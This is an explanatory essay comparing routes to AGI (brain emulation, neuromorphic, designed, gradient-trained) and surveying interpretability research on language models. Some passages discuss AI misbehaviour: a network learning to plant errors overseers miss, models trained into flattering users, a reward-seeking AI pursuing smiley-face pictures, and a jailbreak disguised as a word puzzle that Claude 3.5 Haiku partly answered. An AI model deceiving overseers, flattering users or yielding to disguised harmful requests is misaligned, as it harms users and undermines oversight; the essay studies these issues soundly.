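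The coupling is plausible because emulation and neuromorphic AI share inputs. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon named three inputs to emulation: computer hardware, brain imaging and the computational neuroscience needed to interpret the images. All three would also speed up neuromorphic AI. A team trying to emulate the pharmacist might work out how one of her memory circuits stores new facts long before it could copy the rest of her brain. If the team published its findings, a company could build a brain-inspired pharmacist around that circuit.

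Bostrom noted that AI researchers had often borrowed from biology and psychology. The first artificial neurons came from studies of the brain's anatomy, and reinforcement learning came from behaviourist psychology. But he called it debatable how closely emulation and neuromorphic AI were linked, since people could build an emulation without a theory of how thinking works. In The Conversation he was more confident, writing that work on emulation would "probably spill over" into neuromorphic AI. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, reported that people who knew more neurobiology generally thought it harder to get neuromorphic AI from a partial emulation.

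Some invented numbers show why the strength of the coupling matters. Suppose the risk of disaster is 50% if synthetic AI comes first, 70% if neuromorphic AI does and 30% if emulation does. A funder's push for emulation takes 10 percentage points of probability away from synthetic AI. Because of the coupling, 7 of them go to neuromorphic AI and only 3 to emulation:

- Extra risk from neuromorphic AI: 7 × (0.70 − 0.50) = 1.4 points
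- Risk avoided through emulation: 3 × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.6 points

The total risk rises by 0.8 points, even though the funder supported emulation, the safest of the three routes. Total risk would stay the same if the 10 points split evenly between emulation and neuromorphic AI, because neuromorphic AI is riskier than synthetic AI by the same amount that emulation is safer.

Now suppose that neuromorphic AI's risk is 55% instead of 70%. The ranking is unchanged, but the same push lowers the total risk by 0.25 points. So a funder can't tell from the ranking alone whether the push would help. She also needs to know how much the routes differ in risk and how much of the probability would shift to each one.

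### A second transition

Bostrom expected synthetic AI to ultimately be more powerful than emulations, so if a push for emulation worked and emulations came first, someone would probably build synthetic AI afterwards. The world would then have to survive two dangerous transitions. If synthetic AI came first, emulations might still follow, but Bostrom argued that they would add little risk once a more powerful kind of mind existed. Salamon also thought a world with emulations would be unstable, because if human researchers can design AGI, simulated researchers can design it faster.

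Suppose the second transition raises emulation's total risk in the example from 30% to 45%. The 3 points that reach emulation then reduce overall risk by only 0.15 points, so the push as a whole raises it by 1.25 points. The push would break even if 8 of the 10 points reached emulation.

Even a total risk of 45% is optimistic. The world has a 70% chance of surviving the arrival of emulations, so the total is 45% only if the later move to synthetic AI carries a risk of about 21%. If emulations did not reduce the risk of that move from 50%, the total would be 65%, and emulation would no longer be the safest route. Emulation is safer than going straight to synthetic AI only if emulations can cut the risk of building synthetic AI from 50% to below about 29%.

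The study guide *Superintelligence 27* summarises several reasons Bostrom gave for thinking emulations could help. The transition to AI would be less explosive if society already contained many fast-thinking emulations. Emulations might also find AI easier to control, because they would be closer to it in ability. And the group that built emulations first might have a longer lead over its rivals, and so more time to be careful. He concluded that emulation would probably reduce the risk of the first transition, but that its overall effect, including the second transition, was unclear.

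Salamon calculated that if one country has a four-year lead and its emulations think 1,000 times faster than people, the emulations have 4,000 years of thinking time to design safety measures. This probably overstates the advantage, because some of their work would depend on experiments that would take as long as they do now, and a rival that stole the emulations would gain the same speed.

Most of these arguments concern values, numbers and speed, but Salamon also offered one about transparency. She argued that fast emulations would supply far more researcher thinking per unit of computing power, so they would be more likely to build the next AGI from deep theory and less likely to rely on brute force. If she was right, emulations could build an AI they understand, even if nobody understands the brains they were copied from.

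### Eth's case for emulation first

Eth accepted that synthetic AI would follow emulation, and he wanted emulations to build it. He expected people to prefer uploading someone more ethical than themselves, at least while the technology was new and the choice was publicly debated. These emulations could work on AI safety much faster than biological people. They could also give an AI more examples of human judgement and more feedback on its behaviour in the same amount of time. He argued that if they couldn't make synthetic AI safe, ordinary people would be even less likely to succeed.

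Eth recognised that people might not keep selecting ethical people to emulate. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines a world in which emulations are cheaper than human workers and employers copy the most profitable ones. Hanson expected these emulations to be patient, rational and less prone to mistakes than most people today, which would help with AI safety. But Eth thought fierce competition in this world might also lead firms to treat safeguards as luxuries.

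Eth advised hastening emulation only in ways that do not make neuromorphic AI more likely to come first. He therefore looked for a technology that emulation needs but neuromorphic AI probably doesn't, and chose nanoscale neural probes, which would record activity inside a living brain in finer detail than a single cell. He argued that an emulation has to reproduce what happens inside neurons and synapses, while the builders of neuromorphic AI could fill gaps in their knowledge with their own algorithms.

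The probes would also help neuromorphic AI somewhat, but Eth thought they could still reduce its chance of coming first. Suppose neuromorphic AI is due in 2060, emulation in 2062, and synthetic AI in either 2040 or 2080. Better probes bring neuromorphic AI forward by three years, to 2057, and emulation by six, to 2056. Synthetic AI still comes first if it is due in 2040, but if it is due in 2080, emulation now comes first instead of neuromorphic AI.

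This depends on emulation and neuromorphic AI being due at about the same time. If emulation had been due in 2075, the probes would bring it forward only to 2069 and would mainly help neuromorphic AI arrive before synthetic AI. Eth also warned that probes lagging far behind the rest of neuroscience could be harmful. Something similar has happened since, because researchers can map preserved brains in much more detail than they can record living ones.

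Other people who wanted emulation recommended speeding up other parts of the work. In *Hurry Or Delay Ems?* (2011), Hanson most wanted to hurry the modelling of brain cells. If the cell models came last, computers might by then be powerful enough to run huge numbers of emulations at once, which would be very disruptive. Emulations would arrive more gradually if computing power came last. A later contributor to an online discussion gave nearly opposite advice, which was to improve brain scanning and leave neuron models alone, because developers of neuromorphic AI could use the models.

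### What the experts advised

One participant in the 2009 workshop where Salamon held the poll recalled that almost everyone hoped emulation would come first, and that the only exceptions were people working on AGI. According to another account, people hoped for this mainly because they feared that an AI might improve very suddenly, and they had little optimism about emulation itself. The poll was informal and was about which technology should arrive first, so it didn't settle whether anyone should fund emulation research.

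Few experts seem to have expected this hope to come true. In *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) reported an informal poll taken at an Oxford conference that January. Of the 32 people who answered a question about what the first human-level machine would be, 8 expected an emulation, 12 a brain-inspired system and 12 an AI built from scratch. Only about 41% of attendees returned the survey.

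After the Singularity Summit later that year, the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI) held a two-day workshop that considered whether to speed up emulation. The participants put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14% if synthetic AI came first, whether or not its builders had designed it to be safe. They still advised against speeding up emulation. Their most important tiebreaker was that a push for emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner, which they thought would make success less likely.

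The 14% was the group's guess about unprecedented events, and the organisers acknowledged many shortcomings in how they had collected participants' opinions. The discussions ran to more than ten hours, and most participants worked for the institute. A reader noticed that none of them appeared to be an academic neuroscientist, although the advice depended partly on how easily brain research would lead to AI. The same reader called the discussion "something of a black box" because outsiders could not see how the group had weighed the arguments.

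The cryptographer Wei Dai pointed out that the argument about time also applies to synthetic AI. Muehlhauser agreed and replied that the institute already recommended against speeding up synthetic AI. Combined with that recommendation, the workshop's advice was closer to slowing everything down than to choosing a route.

Dai also objected to treating emulation research as a single field, because some parts of it might contribute little to neuromorphic AI. He thought such parts would be easier to find than AI research that helps only with safety. He had mostly stopped working on decision theory, the study of rational choice, because it seemed to help the builders of unsafe AI as much as it helped safety. He was much more pessimistic about synthetic AI than the 14% implied, and wondered whether the participants had counted partial successes.

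Another reader doubted that waiting for emulation would improve the odds, since people trying to build unsafe AI would get the same extra thinking time. Dai replied that the race would at least be fairer. Safe AI is harder to build, so before emulation its developers would need many more people and much more computing power than their rivals. He thought a small lead might be enough after emulation.

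When a reader e-mailed Armstrong to ask, he said that opinion at the Future of Humanity Institute leaned slightly towards emulation. The reader compared this with the weak consensus against emulation among the workshop's participants, and saw no strong case for pushing either way. In May 2014 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, a project manager at the institute, described a widespread consensus there in favour of slowing all AI research. He added that his colleagues thought emulations could be less safe than AI constructed mathematically. Between 2009 and 2014 this small circle had moved from hoping for emulation to doubting it, though nobody had yet built any of the machines they were comparing.

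### AI arrived without emulation

The companies that built today's leading AI systems chose gradient-trained networks for their performance rather than their transparency. Safety engineers had long distrusted neural networks as black boxes, but the networks kept improving as developers added data and computing power. These networks became the dominant route before anyone could emulate even a worm.

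No push for emulation came close to success, so history is only a weak test of Bostrom's coupling. The Human Brain Project, the EU's large attempt to simulate a brain, is perhaps the nearest thing to such a push. Its advertised benefits included "low-energy technologies with brain-like intelligence" and a new generation of robots, so its planners clearly expected some of their work to contribute to AI. But the leading AI systems of 2026 did not come from it.

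AI has more visibly helped emulation research than the reverse, because AI now does much of the work of mapping brains. Salamon had considered a more ambitious version, in which a partly controlled AGI would help people build emulations, and the emulations would then help build a more sophisticated AGI.

Bostrom's coupling may also have taken effect long before he described it. He listed the perceptron, an early artificial neural network, among the AI techniques that came from brain research. If the perceptron's modern descendants count as neuromorphic AI, brain research produced neuromorphic AI decades before anyone could seriously attempt an emulation.

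### Emulation and enhancement as alternatives

Rapid progress in AI has revived interest in emulation. The Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) gave this progress as a reason to look at the idea again, and its organisers knew of no comprehensive evaluation since Sandberg and Bostrom's in 2008.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes the main objection. It accepts that a true human emulation would be very helpful, since the emulation could make itself more intelligent and then perhaps prevent an AGI from killing everyone. But a project that solved between 5% and 95% of the problems (both figures are rough guesses) would do harm by giving AI developers useful results, and a project that makes progress is much more likely to end up in that range than to finish. The objection is weaker if gradient-trained networks can reach AGI without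 further help from neuroscience, because partial results would then add less to what AI developers can already do.

Even a successful emulation project might not produce a faithful copy. At an event described in Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI risk, worried about highly capable emulations that aren't quite human. If removing part of an emulation's humanity gave it some advantage, its owners might be tempted to do so. The emulation would then lose some of the familiar motives and behaviour that had made this route seem safer.

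Enhancing living people would avoid the problem of copying a brain. In 2014 Bostrom suggested that the most attractive path might be to improve human intelligence first, for example through genetic engineering, and let more capable people oversee the arrival of AI. He accepted that they would also build AI sooner, but thought the tradeoff was worthwhile. But genetic enhancement would be slow. If it worked only before birth, the first enhanced children would need about twenty years to grow up and start doing research.

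Emulation has a similar problem. Bostrom thought promoting emulation made more sense if it was likely to arrive at about the same time as AI. AI is now far ahead, and the Allen Institute has estimated that human emulation is probably a few decades away. Promoting emulation could help with the arrival of AGI only if AI greatly sped up brain research, or if people held back AI development while they waited for emulation.

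## Are gradient-trained networks designed, evolved or brain-inspired?

Gradient-trained networks fit none of the four routes. People design the network's architecture and write the program that trains it, but an automatic search sets the weights, which store almost everything the network learns. Biological neurons inspired the basic unit. The early rankings could therefore support placing these networks near the top or the bottom, depending on which fact seems most important.

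### What people write and what training finds

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI use Llama 3.1 405B, a language model whose weights Meta published in 2024, as their example in *A Full Description of an LLM*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to another supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, the model has 126 layers, each with about four operations in sequence. Each layer first computes several lists of numbers for each token (a word or part of one), then uses them to gather information from earlier tokens. It then puts the result through two rounds of multiplying and adding, much like the two-weight unit. The model therefore takes about 500 steps in sequence to produce a token, with billions of calculations running in parallel within those steps.

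Because the layers share a plan, a programmer can describe the whole network in a few hundred lines of code. The training software is much longer, partly because it coordinates thousands of processors, but people wrote it and can read it. Training then filled in 405 billion weights, very roughly a billion for each line of the network's description, and reading them at one per second would take nearly 13,000 years.

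According to Lockwood's notes on *Llama 3.1*, Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens in batches of about 16 million. That makes roughly a million corrections, each of which could change every weight. People influenced the result by cleaning the text and training the model further on examples of good answers, but they did not set the weights by hand.

A gradient-trained network is synthetic, since nobody copied a brain to make it, but it is not designed AI, since nobody wrote its knowledge or goals in a readable form. Suppose a hospital used such a network as a pharmacist. An inspector could read the code that describes the network in an afternoon and find nothing about warfarin, because the code would be the same if the network had learned to write poetry instead.

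Eth also classed machine learning as synthetic AI in 2017. He named better hardware and AI research, "such as machine learning", as two technologies that would lead to synthetic AGI, and added that better hardware would let researchers use genetic algorithms more. His J-shaped curve therefore treated trained networks as among the tidiest kinds of AGI, a description that fits the hand-written pharmacist but not the fifth pharmacist.

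### How much came from the brain?

Fleuret's *AI milestones* traces neural networks back to 1949, when Donald Hebb proposed the learning principle for neurons that the Dragon Hatchling's designers later used. Two years later Marvin Minsky built a network of 40 artificial neurons that learned by Hebb's principle. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt created a perceptron that classified images of 20 × 20 points.

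Deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, also draws partly on neuroscience. MIRI's survey quotes a textbook that describes deep learning as an attempt to replicate how the brain is thought to process vision, detecting edges first, then patches, then surfaces and finally whole objects.

A language model looks fairly neuromorphic by the brain principles that Bostrom listed. It is a neural network, it processes its input in stages, and developers usually train it partly with rewards. But Bostrom ranked neuromorphic AI last because he expected its builders to copy pieces of biology that they did not understand. Llama's builders do not understand most of what its weights do either, but that is because training set the weights, not because anyone copied them from a brain.

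Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, illustrates one difference between brains and language models with the example of someone who stares into space for ten minutes while working on a hard science question. The person's brain changes during the first five minutes, and the thinking in the next five depends on those changes. A language model's weights stay fixed while it works out an answer. This makes it easier to inspect in one respect, because the network an inspector tested yesterday is the same one working today. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) describes neural networks as "loosely based on the structure of the human brain", and the resemblance doesn't go much further than that.

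### Early verdicts on neural networks

Writers before 2015 also judged neural networks without first deciding which route they belonged to. In 2008, Yudkowsky called them opaque and said that nobody could easily make them transparent, and that their developers had not been thinking about the long-term problems of safe AI. His "nightmare scenario" was a world with mature, powerful AI techniques that could produce unsafe AI, but could not produce safe AI unless researchers redid three decades of work. Developers now have the powerful, opaque techniques he feared, and people still disagree about whether those techniques can be made safe.

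In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank that uses machine learning to recommend mortgage applications for approval. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible, since the algorithm never sees an applicant's race. But the bank's approval rate for black applicants has been falling, and when ten apparently equally qualified people apply as a test, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

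Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagined a bank whose machine learning algorithm discriminates by race when it judges mortgage applications. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network or the product of directed evolution, they thought it might be nearly impossible to find out why, or even how, it does this. If it uses a decision tree or a Bayesian network, an auditor might discover that it relies on addresses and penalises people who were born or used to live in very poor areas. All four methods can learn from data, so Bostrom and Yudkowsky were contrasting readable and unreadable kinds of machine learning, and they grouped neural networks with evolved algorithms.

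The bank's owners could learn more about the neural network than the ten test applicants reveal by changing only one applicant's address and checking whether the decision changes. This might expose the discrimination without explaining how the network combines an address with the other information it uses.

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, used reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns to seek rewards, as a framework for superintelligent machines. In a draft of his chapter, Yudkowsky cited this as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a network would treat a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smiling human face, in which case a powerful AI might fill the galaxy with such pictures. Two years before the chapter appeared, Hibbard complained that it confused a way of training with a type of network.

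Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, answered that reinforcement learning is only a framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them. It does not require a feed-forward neural network, in which signals pass one way from input to output. He was right. Programmers could use the same rewards to adjust five readable rules or 405 billion weights, so an inspector who knows only that a machine learned from rewards can't tell whether she can read it.

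Hibbard also thought the smiley-face example contradicted itself, since it required an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a drawing from a face. This objection is weaker, because an AI rewarded by a separate, less capable network could tell the two apart and still pursue whatever that network scores highly. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Soares (2023) likewise distinguishes an AI's ability to work out what people want from whether it cares about what they want.

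By October 2013 at least one senior person at MIRI, Muehlhauser, expected untidy methods to reach AGI first. In a discussion between MIRI and three outsiders, transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), he guesses that the easiest and fastest route to AGI is "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", a kluge being a clumsy improvisation that works. He contrasts this approach with software such as autopilots, whose builders choose an architecture that lets them guarantee certain things about its behaviour. So MIRI's preference for transparent methods was advice about what to build, rather than a forecast of which methods would reach AGI first.

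Yudkowsky was more willing to accept learned components than his 2008 verdict suggests. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, asked him whether he would put a broad vision system inside a safe AI if Google had built it using something like a neural network. Yudkowsky said he was "basically happy" to do so if people understood the learning algorithm fairly well, the learned numbers were separate from it, and the module did not decide what to do. He was much more nervous about a module taken from a "boiling soup of mutating algorithms" and about learned components that control how an AI modifies itself.

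The fifth pharmacist meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because the weights that help it recognise a prescription also help it choose what to do next. Yudkowsky and Amodei were discussing a learned part in an otherwise human-designed machine, whereas in today's AI agents a learned network does most of the thinking.

### Gradient descent and natural selection

Some writers regard gradient descent as a kind of evolution, and the two-weight unit shows why. Suppose a computer starts from the unit's original weights, which gave an error of 1. Instead of calculating the gradient, it tries four mutations, each of which moves both weights up or down by 0.05:

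| Change to first weight | Change to second weight | New error | Fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.7225 | 0.2775 |
| −0.05 | +0.05 | 0.9025 | 0.0975 |
| +0.05 | −0.05 | 1.1025 | −0.1025 |
| −0.05 | −0.05 | 1.3225 | −0.3225 |

The computer then multiplies each change by the fall in error and adds up the results for each weight, so that better mutations count for more. The total is 0.02 for the first weight and 0.04 for the second. As with the gradient, this means both weights should rise, and the second should rise twice as much.

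In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman makes the general argument that, given a handful of assumptions, a population's traits change on average in the direction of the fitness gradient. Calculating the gradient finds the same direction far more efficiently. For a unit with two weights, four trials are enough to find it. Testing Llama's weights one at a time would take 405 billion trials for a single correction, whereas calculating the whole gradient takes a few times as much work as running the network once.

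The resemblance to animal evolution is weaker, because natural selection and gradient descent adjust different things. Natural selection changes a genome, which guides the growth of a brain, which then learns from experience. Gradient descent changes the weights directly. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, and each is one of four letters, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome takes up about 750 megabytes. At two bytes each, Llama's weights take up 810 gigabytes, more than 1,000 times as much.

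A forum post called *Natural selection vs gradient descent* suggests that gradient descent is more like the learning a brain does during its lifetime than like natural selection. Natural selection shaped the brain's architecture and its rules for learning. On this view, researchers do that job for an artificial network when they choose an architecture and decide to train it by gradient descent.

Gradient descent also uses more detailed information than natural selection. Natural selection depends on which organisms leave descendants, and Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that in our ancestors it could accumulate only a handful of bits per generation. Gradient descent computes a separate correction for every weight from each batch of text, so it can store far more detail. However, it works within a fixed architecture, while natural selection can also produce new ways to build an organism.

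Neither process leaves an explanation of why a change helped. The gradient shows how fast each weight should rise, but not what the weight is for. Gradient descent also doesn't always remove useless parts. If the 7 in the evolved program x + x + 7 × (x − x) were a trainable weight, changing it would never affect the answer, so its gradient would be zero and gradient descent would not change it.

People who disagree about AI risk tend to agree that natural selection and gradient descent are different, but they draw opposite conclusions from this. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that natural selection favoured simple solutions because everything had to fit into a small genome. It sometimes made people honest and friendly because that was simpler than encoding a complete guide to when lying helps. Gradient descent has room for a huge number of separate patterns of behaviour, so they don't expect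 it to produce honest AI in the same way.

AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks the differences make evolution a poor guide to what can go wrong with AI. Pessimists often point out that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people invented contraception. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope replies that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not attach rewards to that concept. A network trained on human writing does encounter the ideas its developers care about. That makes the contraception example less worrying, though a network may learn an idea without being guided by it.

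### White boxes and grown minds

In their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", Pope and Nora Belrose called AIs "white boxes" and brains "black boxes". Parents cannot see or adjust the connections in a child's brain, so they rely on role models, rewards and punishments. These usually work, but children sometimes do the opposite of what their parents want. Developers can calculate how to change every weight in a network to make a desired answer more likely. They can also reset the network's memory after an experiment and repeat it.

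Yudkowsky and Soares compare networks with ordinary programs instead, and find the networks much less transparent. The second chapter of their book is titled "Grown, Not Crafted", and the book's online *Resources for Chapter 2* stress that AIs are unlike handcrafted software although they are code. Another supplement, *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its builders could explain what every number in it meant, but they could not predict its moves, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky had pointed out, because it calculated the consequences of a move better than they could.

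Amodei credits Chris Olah, a fellow co-founder of Anthropic, with the saying that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers set the conditions, as a gardener does for a plant, but they do not choose the resulting structure.

A network can be easier to examine than a brain and harder to explain than a chess program, so the two comparisons do not conflict. Byrnes made much the same point in his reply to Belrose and Pope. He wanted everyone to stop using the terms "black box" and "white box", which have different meanings in different fields, and offered two facts that he hoped both sides could accept:

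- If a language model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, it might take decades to give a satisfying explanation of why it didn't answer "banana". If an aircraft tends to pitch left in thin air, its designers can probably explain why fairly quickly.
- Anyone who trains a language model can view all its weights and activity and adjust the weights by gradient descent. Nobody can do this even to a mouse.

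In the terms used for the four pharmacists, Byrnes's apple example is about understanding and his mouse example is about access. He thought neither fact alone was enough to make anyone optimistic or pessimistic about AI. Kaj Sotala, commenting on Byrnes's post, expected that researchers would be able to answer questions like the one about the apple in less than a decade if developers didn't keep switching to architectures that work entirely differently.

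Soares objected that there is a "huge gap between having the weights and understanding what's going on in there". Pope replied that the argument had almost nothing to do with understanding. He meant that people can control a system better if their training method uses its inner workings, even if they don't understand how it works. Both agreed that developers have access to an AI's weights, and Pope did not dispute that developers lack understanding. They disagreed about how much control access alone gives developers.

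Suppose the fifth pharmacist sometimes dispenses aspirin to patients on warfarin. Its developers can collect these cases and train the network on them until the mistakes stop, without learning how it decides. No hospital could do that with a human pharmacist, so Belrose and Pope are right that access is valuable. But the developers would know only that the network gives the right answers in the cases they tried, since networks with very different weights can pass the same test.

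Belrose and Pope also claimed that if an AI were secretly planning to kill someone, gradient descent would "notice" and make the plan less likely. Gradient descent changes a weight only if the change would affect the measured error, so it does not detect the plan itself. But if the weights behind a plan could do something more useful during training, gradient descent will tend to repurpose them. Sam Marks, an AI researcher who also commented on Byrnes's post, agreed that this probably makes it harder for an AI to keep habits of thought that don't help it in training.

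But Marks worried about cases in which deception does help. If people reward answers that look good to them, a network may learn to introduce errors they will not catch, and gradient descent would then strengthen the deception. In a milder case that has already happened, training often rewarded language models for flattering their users, as Yudkowsky and Soares note in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*. The developers had complete access to the weights, but gradient descent optimized the score they had chosen.

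Byrnes's larger objection was that Belrose and Pope had drawn their evidence from language models. He argued that a brain-like AGI would keep learning, so even reading a newspaper could change it and put earlier experiments in doubt. Belrose denied that the argument depended on language models. Developers could let such an AI learn during the experiments, cut its reasoning short or return it to an earlier state, which are real advantages over working with people.

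Access also depends on who the inspector works for. Anyone can download Llama's weights, but the companies with the most capable models generally keep theirs private, so outsiders cannot inspect them without special permission.

In *More Was Possible*, a review of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, Clara Collier questions how much of an argument can rest on the word "grown". She asks why they spend so much time on particular architectures if their argument doesn't depend on any of them. Developers may change how they train networks. *Intentional design*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a plan to steer what a network learns from each piece of training data. Goodfire's researchers would first have to know what the network is learning. If the plan works, people will choose more of what goes into the weights, and gradient-trained networks will become a little more like designed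 AI.

For now, gradient training shares some features with each of the older routes:

| Route | What people write | How the rest is found | Access | Prior human experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed AI | Knowledge, reasoning and goals | Little is left to find | Complete | Long experience with ordinary software |
| Evolved AI | The scoring test and the rules for variation | Random variation and selection | Complete for software | Some, with small programs and circuits |
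| Neuromorphic AI | Methods borrowed from the brain, and perhaps a reward function | Learning from experience | Complete, but the contents may keep changing | Very little |
| Whole brain emulation | Models of neurons | Copying one person's brain and estimating missing values | Complete for the copy, not the original | Long experience with people, if the copy is accurate |
| Gradient-trained network | The architecture, training program and measure of error | Many small corrections based on data | Complete for whoever holds the weights | A few years with language models |

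## How readable have gradient-trained networks proved to be?

Gradient-trained networks have proved more readable than their reputation as black boxes suggested, but people can still read only parts of them. Researchers studying the fifth pharmacist could probably find internal activity that tracks warfarin. With more work and some luck, they could explain why it withheld one order for aspirin. A safety inspector would most like to know whether it wants its patients to stay well, and researchers could not verify that.

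### Why one neuron is hard to read

Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal activity. Studying what makes each artificial neuron active often fails to explain a language model, because many neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives superposition as one likely reason. A network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

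Four neurons, for example, can represent six concepts if each concept activates a different pair:

| Concept | Active neurons |
|---|---|
| Warfarin | 1 and 2 |
| Football | 1 and 3 |
| Paris | 1 and 4 |
| Rain | 2 and 3 |
| Jazz | 2 and 4 |
| Anger | 3 and 4 |

An inspector who watches only neuron 1 sees it respond to warfarin, football and Paris, and can't make sense of it. The network itself can't distinguish some combinations of concepts. Warfarin and anger together activate all four neurons, and so do football and jazz. The arrangement works only if few of the concepts come up at once. That is usually true of text, since a sentence about warfarin mentions almost nothing else a model has learned about.

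### Separating activity into features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the first network's activity as a long list of features, nearly all of which are zero at any moment. The training aims to keep as few features active as possible while preserving enough information to rebuild the original activity.

Suppose a sentence about warfarin activates neurons 1 and 2. An autoencoder with one feature for each neuron needs two active features to reconstruct this pattern, while an autoencoder with one feature for each pair of neurons needs only one. If training adds a penalty of 0.1 for every active feature, the penalty is 0.2 for the first autoencoder and 0.1 for the second, so training favours the features that match the concepts.

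This process does not show what a feature means, so researchers read the passages of text that activate it and choose a label. McDermott's complaint about programs with parts named UNDERSTAND applies to these labels too, although researchers can test a label by changing the feature and observing the effect.

Some researchers now doubt that networks need this untangling. Nick Cammarata, of Goodfire, worked on the research that made superposition widely known, but now thinks researchers misread the main evidence for it. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in a newer model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job, and that only about 2–4% remain unexplained. He attributes the difference to better tools and more modern networks.

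Cammarata thinks many neurons look jumbled because they develop new uses from old ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think these uses were unrelated. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, highlights another claim from Cammarata's essay, that sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons.

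Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how much weak activity he ignores. If he is right, researchers can skip a demanding step, but they would still have to work out what the neurons do together. Anyone could read a single XCON rule, yet the program as a whole became very hard to maintain.

### From Dallas to Austin

Anthropic's researchers have used features to trace how a model reaches a particular answer. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from 2024, an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly supplied "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The answer is the same either way. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language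 Model*, investigated as follows:

1. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder, with 30 million features. It predicts what parts of the model will output, so its features can stand in for the model's neurons.
2. They ran the sentence through the model, recorded which features became active, and grouped those with related meanings, such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital".
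3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later ones and dropped the minor contributions. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram in which arrows lead from the words of the prompt through features to the answer.
4. They changed the activity inside the real model to check whether it behaved as the graph predicted.

In the third step, a feature's contribution is its activity multiplied by the weight that connects it to the later feature. To use invented numbers, suppose "Texas" has an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.6, while "say a capital" has an activity of 1 and a weight of 0.5. They contribute 1.2 and 0.5 to "say Austin", for a total of 1.7. Without "Texas", the total would be 0.5.

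The graph showed both steps. "Dallas" activated "Texas", and "Texas" combined with the features about capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, it gave answers that weren't capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the two steps, because a memorised sentence about Dallas would not have led to Sacramento. But the graph also had arrows directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model apparently used a shortcut at the same time.

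The method can also reveal what can't be seen in the output. When Haiku wrote a second line to rhyme with "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before it wrote the line's first word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found such planning in about half of the poems they examined.

These cases are the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues reported that it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A graph often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows after researchers remove the minor ones. A trained researcher can usually see the overall picture within an hour or two, but checking it takes longer.

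The graphs have gaps, partly because the features only approximate the model. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neurons in a smaller, 18-layer model with these features, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. For a single prompt, the researchers can add a correction that makes the outputs match exactly, but they cannot interpret the correction. The method also does not explain why a model draws information from one earlier word rather than another.

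It is also poor at explaining why something didn't happen. In one test, a user disguised a dangerous request as a word puzzle, and Haiku began to answer before refusing. The graphs showed where the answer came from, but not why the features for refusing had stayed inactive. An inspector would have the same trouble explaining why the fifth pharmacist dispensed an order that it should have held.

A graph can even be wrong about the number of steps. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* describes tests of a transcoder on a small artificial network whose logic the researchers already knew. The transcoder sometimes represented a chain of several steps as a set of single steps, and the penalty for active features encouraged this. A graph might therefore show Dallas leading directly to Austin when the model had used Texas as an intermediate step. Suppressing features in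 the real model can catch some of these errors, which is why the Sacramento result is more convincing than the graph alone.

### A simpler tool for a practical job

A researcher can find meaningful features and still be unable to do much with them. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a model. A linear probe is much like the unit with two weights, but its inputs are the numbers inside the network and it has one weight for each. Researchers train it on labelled examples until a high total means "harmful".

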